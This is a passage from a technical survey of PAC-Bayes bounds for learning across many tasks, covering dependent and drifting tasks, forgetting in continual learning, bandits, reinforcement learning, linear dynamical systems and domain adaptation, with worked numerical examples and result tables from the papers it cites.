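| Split-CIFAR-10, convolutional | 100 × 453 | 200 | 12 | 0.874 | 0.527 |
| Split-CIFAR-10, transformer | 30 × 1,248 | 200 | 27 | 0.660 | 0.280 |
| Split-CIFAR-100, convolutional | 100 × 450 | 1,500 | 36 | 0.994 | 0.830 |
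| Split-CIFAR-100, transformer | 30 × 1,250 | 550 | 100 | 0.905 | 0.658 |

Random guessing has an error of 0.5 on two classes, 0.667 on three and 0.9 on ten. By that standard, four of the eight bounds for networks trained alone are vacuous, while all eight joint bounds are informative. The bound of 0.830 is only just below the error of guessing. The transformer has 5.5 million weights, but it started from weights pretrained on another image collection, which helps explain how so few numbers could be enough.

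Encoding the tasks jointly also saves bits. In one Folktables example, the task-specific numbers took 19 bits per task when encoded together and 43 when encoded separately.

An ordinary test set would give a tighter guarantee. If the user held out 12,000 of the 60,000 MNIST images and the networks misclassified 15% of them, the kl bound for a fixed set of networks would be 0.158.

### The price of an unseen task

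The shared directions for the MNIST tasks take 2,323 bits to encode, which corresponds to a divergence of 1,610. This adds little to the bound on the observed tasks only because it is divided among all the images, which gives 0.027 per image. A bound on an unseen task has to divide it among the 30 tasks instead, because the learner chose the directions by looking at those tasks. That gives 54 per task, which makes the bound vacuous. Reducing this to 0.1 would take about 16,000 tasks if the code for the directions stayed the same length. Even if the directions had been fixed in advance, going from the 30 observed tasks to a new one would raise the bound from 0.196 to about 0.50.

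The bounds are more informative for the 953 product-review tasks. Zakerinia and Lampert computed bounds only for the observed products, and their bound for linear classifiers is 0.38. Extending it to an unseen product would raise it to about 0.44, an estimate that follows from the kl inequality and assumes the choice of prior adds nothing.

 

The published bounds in the tables above for MNIST, Folktables, product reviews and CIFAR all concern tasks that the learner had already seen.

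Once a new task has labelled data, an ordinary single-task bound applies, with the shared directions held fixed and a few random ones added in case the shared ones don't suit the task. Zakerinia and colleagues computed such bounds for new tasks from each data set. Compared with training a network from scratch, reusing the shared directions lowered the average bound from 0.604 to 0.151 with shuffled pixels and from 0.700 to 0.283 with the transformer on split-CIFAR-10, but only from 0.581 to 0.497 with permuted labels.

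## What if new tasks are not drawn like the old ones?

The guarantees for unseen tasks so far assume, as Pentina and Lampert did in 2014, that old and new tasks are drawn independently from one fixed environment. Real tasks often violate this assumption. Schools in the same district share teachers, so their exam results depend on each other, and a new curriculum can make next year's schools different from this year's. Weaker assumptions can also support a guarantee, but they must still connect the old tasks to the new one.

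### Tasks that depend on each other

In *Lifelong Learning with Non-i.i.d. Tasks*, Pentina and Lampert (2015) first dropped only the assumption that tasks are independent and kept the fixed environment. In their example, each task is to predict the outcome of a chess game. Games that share a player are dependent, even if each game on its own is a typical draw from the environment.

This affects only the step from the observed tasks to new ones. Pentina and Lampert repair it by applying the method of Ralaivola and colleagues to whole tasks, which they sort into groups of independent tasks. A task may belong to several groups. Each group has a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights of the groups that contain a given task must add up to 1. With k groups of total weight w, the environment term becomes

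√(w/n) · [KL(𝒬‖𝒫) + ln(2k/δ) + 1/8],

while the terms within tasks stay the same. Independent tasks need only one group, so w = k = 1 and we recover the 2014 bound. If every task depends on every other, w equals n and the environment term never shrinks.

Suppose 100 games come from 25 matches of four games each, and no player plays in two matches. The first games of all the matches form one independent group, the second games another, and so on, so w = k = 4. With KL(𝒬‖𝒫) = 5, δ = 0.05 and the best λ, the environment penalty rises from 0.21 to 0.45. A user who kept only the first game of each match would have 25 independent tasks and a penalty of 0.42, so including the extra games does almost nothing to improve the bound. Pentina and Lampert point out that the user may restrict the bound to such a subset of the tasks, but must choose it before seeing the data.

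*Lifelong Learning with Non-i.i.d. Tasks* includes no experiments with dependent tasks. The reply to its NeurIPS reviews explains that the algorithm would be the same as in 2014.

### Environments that change in a regular way

If the environment changes, a prior that suited the old tasks may not suit the next one. Pentina and Lampert propose learning a transfer algorithm instead, a rule that takes the samples from the previous and current tasks and returns a posterior for the current task. The learner can then use old tasks to learn how to carry information from one task to the next, even if no single prior suits them all.

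Their condition is that each transfer algorithm has the same expected loss at every step, given everything that happened up to two tasks earlier. The environment may change a lot between tasks, provided that the algorithm copes equally well with every change on average. With probability at least 1−δ, for all 𝒬 at once,

L(𝒬) ≤ L̂(𝒬) + [KL(𝒬‖𝒫) + ln(2/δ) + 1/2]/√(n−1) + [KL(𝒬‖𝒫) + Σ E_𝒬[KL(ρ_i‖π_i)] + ln(2/δ)]/((n−1)√m) + 1/(8√m).

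Here 𝒫 and 𝒬 are distributions over transfer algorithms. The first task has no predecessor, so n−1 replaces n. The prior π_i for task i may depend on earlier tasks, so it can be the previous task's posterior.

The proof must handle overlapping pairs, since the second task is in both (1,2) and (2,3). Pentina and Lampert separate the pairs ending in an even-numbered task from those ending in an odd-numbered one. Within each group, the deviations from the expected loss form a martingale difference sequence, so the martingale argument from Seldin and colleagues applies. Splitting the pairs raises the constant in the environment term from 1/8 to 1/2.

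They illustrate the bound with a toy problem in which the learner separates two classes of points in the plane, and the data rotate by 30 degrees from one task to the next. Each transfer algorithm rotates the previous sample by some angle α and then trains a linear classifier on both samples together, so the learner has to find a good α. With 2 to 11 observed tasks of 10 examples each, minimising an approximation of the bound gave an average test error of 14.2% on the next task. The error was 15.0% without transfer and 13.5% with the correct angle, so the learner got about half of the possible improvement.

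The objective uses the value at the mean angle, while the theorem uses the average over angles drawn from 𝒬. Even without this difference, the theorem would have guaranteed nothing here, because with 11 tasks and δ = 0.05 the environment term is at least 1.3 even if 𝒬 = 𝒫.

One NeurIPS reviewer called the condition very restrictive and thought it unlikely that every algorithm in a family would have exactly the same error at every step. Pentina and Lampert replied that the errors need to match only in expectation, but agreed that allowing for small deviations would be worthwhile. In the toy problem, the condition would still hold if each rotation were a random angle from one fixed distribution. It would fail if the rotation sped up, because an angle that worked for the old tasks would be too small for the next one.

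The reviewer also compared this setting to distribution drift, where the data for a single hypothesis change over time. Theories of drift assume that each change is small, and their bounds are tightest when the learner discards old data. Here the changes may be large, and old tasks stay useful because they show how well each transfer algorithm works.

If tasks change without a regular pattern, the guarantee has to include the size of the change. Liu considers new tasks from a different environment and adds a mismatch term, which is √(D/2) for a loss between 0 and 1, where D is the per-example KL divergence between the old and new distributions. A divergence of 0.02 adds 0.1 to the bound and a divergence of 2 adds 1, however many old tasks the learner has seen. D is infinite if the new environment never produces something that the old one produced with positive probability.

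### Learning new tasks without forgetting old ones

A continual learner also has to stay good at its earlier tasks, often without access to their data. Let ρ_old be the posterior after an old task and ρ_new the posterior after the learner has gone on to train on a new task. Friedman and Meir (2024), in *Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning*, define forgetting as

L_old(ρ_new) − L_old(ρ_old),

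where L_old is the expected loss on the old task. The definition concerns new data from the old task, so memorising the old training examples doesn't help. Forgetting is negative if training on the new task also improves performance on the old one.

Friedman and Meir apply the change of measure with ρ_old, which doesn't depend on the new task's sample, as the prior. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a λ fixed in advance, with probability at least 1−δ and for all ρ_new at once,

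L_old(ρ_new) ≤ L̂_new(ρ_new) + KL(ρ_new‖ρ_old)/λ + (1/λ)·ln E_ρ_old[exp(λ(L_old(h) − L_new(h)))] + ln(1/δ)/λ + λ/(8m).

Subtracting L_old(ρ_old) from both sides gives a bound on forgetting. Unusually, the left side concerns the old task, while the sample on the right comes from the new one. The third term, called domain disagreement, accounts for this difference. It is zero if every hypothesis has the same loss on both tasks.

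An example shows the limits of this bound as a training objective. Suppose λ = 100 and 99% of the weight of ρ_old lies on hypotheses with a loss of 0.05 on the old task and 0.5 on the new one. The other 1% lies on hypotheses with the reverse losses. The disagreement term is then 0.40. If the learner moves all its weight to the second group, its loss on the old task rises to 0.5. Without its two sampling terms, the bound is also 0.50, so it is exact. If the learner keeps its weights unchanged, its loss on the old task remains about 0.05, but the bound is 0.90. A learner that minimises the bound will therefore move its weight to the second group and forget the old task.

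Friedman and Meir's algorithm minimises only the first two terms, the loss on the new sample and the divergence from the old posterior. They drop the disagreement term because it doesn't depend on ρ_new. But computing the bound still requires that term, and estimating it takes data from the old task. Friedman and Meir used a separate test set for every earlier task, and a user with such test sets could measure the forgetting directly.

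The experiments tested the algorithm on sequences of 100 artificial tasks and 80 tasks made from MNIST images. In the artificial tasks, a line separates two classes. Its angle either stays within 10 degrees of a reference angle, drifts by up to 10 degrees per task, or turns by 90 degrees halfway through. The networks shared their lower layers across tasks but had a separate output layer for each task. The table compares the algorithm with plain training, which only minimises the loss on the current task. The last three columns show results for the algorithm with the KL penalty.

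| Tasks | Old-task loss, plain training | Old-task loss, KL penalty | Bound on old-task loss | Forgetting | Bound on forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar angles | 5.4% | 3.2% | 5.3% | −11.5% | −9.4% |
| Gradual drift | 4.3% | 2.8% | 4.8% | −10.6% | −8.6% |
| 90-degree turn | 11.7% | 10.2% | 12.0% | −7.4% | −5.6% |
| MNIST, permuted pixels | 21.1% | 21.2% | 22.8% | −6.9% | −5.2% |
| MNIST, random two-way labels | 19.0% | 18.4% | 21.9% | −10.2% | −6.8% |

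The bounds are within 1.6 to 3.5 percentage points of the measured values. The networks did better on old tasks at the end than right after learning them, because the shared layers kept improving. This also happened with plain training, which has no protection against forgetting. The experiments therefore show that the bounds can be tight when little forgetting occurs, but they hardly test what happens when networks forget a lot. On the MNIST tasks, the KL penalty made no clear difference. When Friedman and Meir gave more weight to recent artificial tasks, the measured forgetting was still negative, but the bounds became positive and so no longer ruled out forgetting.

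They also study learners that use exact Gibbs posteriors. Such a learner multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by exp(−λL̂_i(h)) after task i, so the order of the tasks makes no difference to the final weights. Assume that hypotheses that do well on task i also tend to do well on the other tasks together, in the sense that the corresponding exponential factors have a non-negative covariance under the original prior π. Then the expected loss on task i, averaged over its samples, is at most

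L_i(π) + λ/(8m),

however many tasks follow. This sounds weak, because L_i(π) is the loss before any learning. But an intermediate step of the proof gives a stronger limit, with the average of −(1/λ)·ln E_π[exp(−λL̂_i(h))] in place of L_i(π). This is the same score that PACOH uses to compare priors. Suppose that 1% of the prior weight is on hypotheses with no loss on task i, and the rest is on hypotheses with a loss of 0.5. With λ = 100 and m = 1,000, the stated limit is 0.51 and the stronger one is about 0.06. A learner trained on task i alone would have the same limit, so under this assumption the later tasks do no harm to the guarantee. Neural networks only approximate a Gibbs posterior, and the result doesn't cover the errors that build up from one approximation to the next.

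Friedman and Meir believe theirs are the first general PAC-Bayes bounds on forgetting. Earlier, *Flattening Sharpness for Dynamic Gradient Projection Memory Benefits Continual Learning* (2021) used a PAC-Bayes bound on the joint loss over an old and a new task to justify looking for flat regions of the loss. When there are many tasks, Friedman and Meir bound the average forgetting over all earlier ones, so a learner could forget one task completely and still have a good average. *Lifelong Learning with Weighted Majority Votes*, by Pentina and Urner, gives a guarantee for every observed task. Their method can need fewer examples than learning each task alone, and how many fewer depends on how diverse the tasks are.

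### Bandit tasks

A learner that chooses actions faces a further difficulty, because what it learned on old tasks changes the data it collects on new ones. *PAC-Bayesian Lifelong Learning For Multi-Armed Bandits* (Flynn, Reeb and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of choosing flu treatments for a short series of patients, where each flu strain is a task. After several strains, the learner may start each new one with a treatment that has usually worked. The records of treatments and outcomes are then not independent across strains, even though the strains themselves can still be independent draws from one environment.

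In their setting, each of the n tasks is a bandit problem with K actions and m rounds. A prior π is a distribution over actions, and a fixed algorithm updates it after every round. The aim is a high average reward over the m rounds of a new task. With probability at least 1−δ, this transfer reward is at least the estimated reward on the observed tasks minus

- (1/λ₁ + 1/(nλ₂))·KL(𝒬‖𝒫), for learning the prior;
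- D/λ₂, where D is the divergence from the prior averaged over all tasks and rounds;
- λ₁/(8n), for uncertainty about the environment;
- λ₂(e−2)/(b·m), for the variance of the reward estimates, where b is the smallest probability of any action;
- ln(2/δ)/λ₁ + ln(2m/δ)/(nλ₂), for the confidence level;
- c_n, for the dependence of each task's data on earlier tasks.

The user must fix λ₁ and λ₂ in advance, and λ₂ can be at most b·m. A second version of the bound caps the importance weights at 1+τ, has λ₂(1+τ)²/(8m) as its variance term, and puts no limit on λ₂.

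The proof assumes that, for any fixed prior, the expected reward on later tasks is at least as high as on earlier ones. Flynn and colleagues expect this to hold because the learner keeps improving how it explores. But as the learner concentrates on actions that usually work, it collects less information about the others, which could lower the expected reward under a prior that favours them.

The term c_n measures how much the particular data from earlier tasks affect the expected reward on later ones. It is hard to compute, but it doesn't depend on 𝒬, so the learner can ignore it during training. Flynn and colleagues assume that c_n approaches zero as the number of tasks grows, and they set it to zero when they report the bound. The reported values are therefore guarantees only if this assumption holds and c_n is already negligible after 100 tasks.

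They tested the method on up to 100 tasks of 20 rounds each. In the first two environments, a fifth of the actions pay off about 80% of the time and the rest about 20%. In the third, half of the actions vary widely from task to task and the other half have average rewards that rise from 0.2 to 0.8. The baseline uses the average of all earlier posteriors as the next prior.

| Environment | Reward, baseline | Best reward, capped bound | Best value of the capped bound |
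|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 0.779 | 0.798 | 0.238 |
| 20 actions | 0.720 | 0.796 | −0.071 |
| 20 actions, harder | 0.626 | 0.715 | Below 0 |
| Same, with an informed hyperprior | – | 0.797 | 0.339 |

Training with the capped bound gave higher rewards than the baseline, especially with 20 actions. The guarantees were far below the actual rewards, and two of the four were useless because a reward can't be negative anyway. In the last row, the hyperprior favoured the action that is usually best, so part of the improvement came from what the researchers already knew about the environment.

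The settings that gave the highest rewards can't give a useful guarantee. With λ₁ = 500, λ₂ = 45 and τ = 0.1, the environment and variance terms alone subtract 0.96 from the guaranteed reward after 100 tasks. The version of the bound without capping was below zero in every test. With 10 actions and 5% random exploration, b can be as low as 0.005, so λ₂ can be at most 0.1, and an average divergence of only 0.1 then subtracts a full unit of reward. Training with the uncapped version gave the highest rewards when λ₂ was far above this limit, where the theorem doesn't apply.

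### Reinforcement learning and dynamical systems

In reinforcement learning, an action also affects the situations that the learner meets next. *Statistical Guarantees for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning using PAC-Bayes Theory* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces EPIC, an algorithm for long sequences of reinforcement learning tasks. EPIC learns a distribution over the parameters of a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and draws a starting policy from that distribution for each new task. After every B tasks, it updates the distribution from their data and then empties its memory. Like Recursive PAC-Bayes, EPIC moves the prior in stages, but only part of the way towards the latest posterior.

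The theorem bounds the expected loss, here the negative total reward over H steps, by the training loss plus

2H√B · ( v/√n + 1/n^((1−γ)/2) ).

The bound holds with probability at least 1−2·exp(−n^γ), for a γ between 0 and 1. The quantity v is proportional to r/√s, where r is the largest change in the policy distribution between updates and s is the smallest non-zero probability that any of these distributions gives to an event. The theorem also assumes that each policy depends on earlier ones only through the one just before it.

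Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping about B = 25 tasks in memory. With 2,000 tasks and γ = 1/4, the second part of the penalty is then 0.58H, more than half of the highest possible reward. The first part is a bigger problem because EPIC's practical version uses Gaussian distributions, which give some events an arbitrarily small positive probability. This makes s zero and the penalty infinite, so the theorem guarantees nothing for the version they tested.

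The trained objective also differs from the bound. It penalises the KL divergence between the Gaussian posterior and the prior, whereas the bound as stated has no KL term. Zhang and colleagues tested EPIC on simulated walking robots and other control problems, with 1,000 or 2,000 tasks in each environment. EPIC learned faster than six other methods in most environments, and removing the KL penalty made learning slower and less stable. As with the neural networks trained on many tasks, these results support the penalty as a regulariser but not the guarantee.

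Dependence also arises when the learner only observes. In *PAC-Bayesian Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Identification of Linear Dynamical Systems*, Huang and Michailidis (2026) study systems whose next state is the current state multiplied by an unknown matrix A, plus noise. Each system is a task, and the learner must estimate its matrix from a short recording. The states in a recording depend on each other, but the tasks are still drawn independently from one environment.

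Their prior is a Gaussian over matrices, with a learned centre and covariance, and the posterior for a new system has an exact formula. In one dimension, the estimate is an average of the prior's centre and the ordinary least-squares estimate, weighted by how certain each is. If the centre is 0.9, the least-squares estimate from the recording is 0.7 and both are equally certain, the result is 0.8. A longer recording would bring the result closer to 0.7.

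The analysis requires that the noise has mean zero given the past, that large noise values are rare, and that the system doesn't grow quickly over the recording. A martingale argument then applies to the prediction errors. The bound on future prediction errors combines the fit to the recording, the divergence of the posterior from the learned prior, and the quality of that prior. Huang and Michailidis train with what they call a surrogate for the bound, which keeps the trade-off between fit and divergence but learns a single prior instead of a distribution over priors. They report better predictions from short recordings on synthetic data and brain scans.

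### One source and one target

In domain adaptation, the learner has labelled data from one source task and wants to do well on one target task, for which it has inputs but few or no labels. For example, it may have labelled reviews of books but only unlabelled reviews of kitchen appliances. There is no environment of tasks to average over, so any guarantee for the target depends on how the source and target distributions are related.

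Pascal Germain, Amaury Habrard and colleagues developed PAC-Bayes bounds for this problem in papers from 2013, 2016 and 2020. Their approach uses the two-class identity from the analysis of majority votes, which splits the loss into half the disagreement rate D(ρ) and the tandem loss T(ρ):

L(ρ) = ½·D(ρ) + T(ρ).

Applying this to the source and the target and taking the difference gives

L_target(ρ) ≤ L_source(ρ) + ½·|D_target(ρ) − D_source(ρ)| + |T_target(ρ) − T_source(ρ)|.

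The learner can estimate the source loss from the source labels, and it can estimate both disagreement rates from inputs alone. These estimates carry the usual PAC-Bayes penalties. But estimating T_target(ρ), the rate at which two hypotheses are both wrong on the target, requires target labels.

A better proof can't remove this difficulty. Suppose the source loss is 0.1, with a disagreement rate of 0.16 and a tandem loss of 0.02. If the target has the same inputs and labels, its loss is also 0.1. If it has the same inputs but every label is reversed, its loss is 0.9 and its tandem loss is 0.82. The learner has the same data in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

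Leaving out T_target(ρ) is riskier than leaving out Friedman and Meir's disagreement term. Their term doesn't depend on the new posterior, so dropping it doesn't change which posterior minimises their bound. Because T_target(ρ) depends on ρ, a learner that minimises only the parts it can estimate may choose hypotheses that agree with each other on the target but make the same errors there.

The 2016 paper replaces the difference in tandem losses with a ratio. If every labelled example is at most β times as likely under the target as under the source, then T_target(ρ) is at most β·T_source(ρ), so

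L_target(ρ) ≤ ½·D_target(ρ) + β·T_source(ρ).

With β = 3 and the numbers above, the bound is 0.14, compared with 0.30 from multiplying the whole source loss by 3. The bound needs an extra term for target examples that could never occur in the source, and this term can be as large as their total probability. If the labels are reversed, no target example could occur in the source, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be. Estimating β without target labels requires assuming that each input has the same label probabilities in both tasks.

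A few labelled target examples can replace this assumption. If a posterior learned only from source data makes 10 mistakes on 100 labelled target examples, it can also serve as the prior, so the divergence between the two is zero. PAC-Bayes-kl then limits its target loss to 0.23 at 95% confidence, whatever the relation between the source and target tasks.
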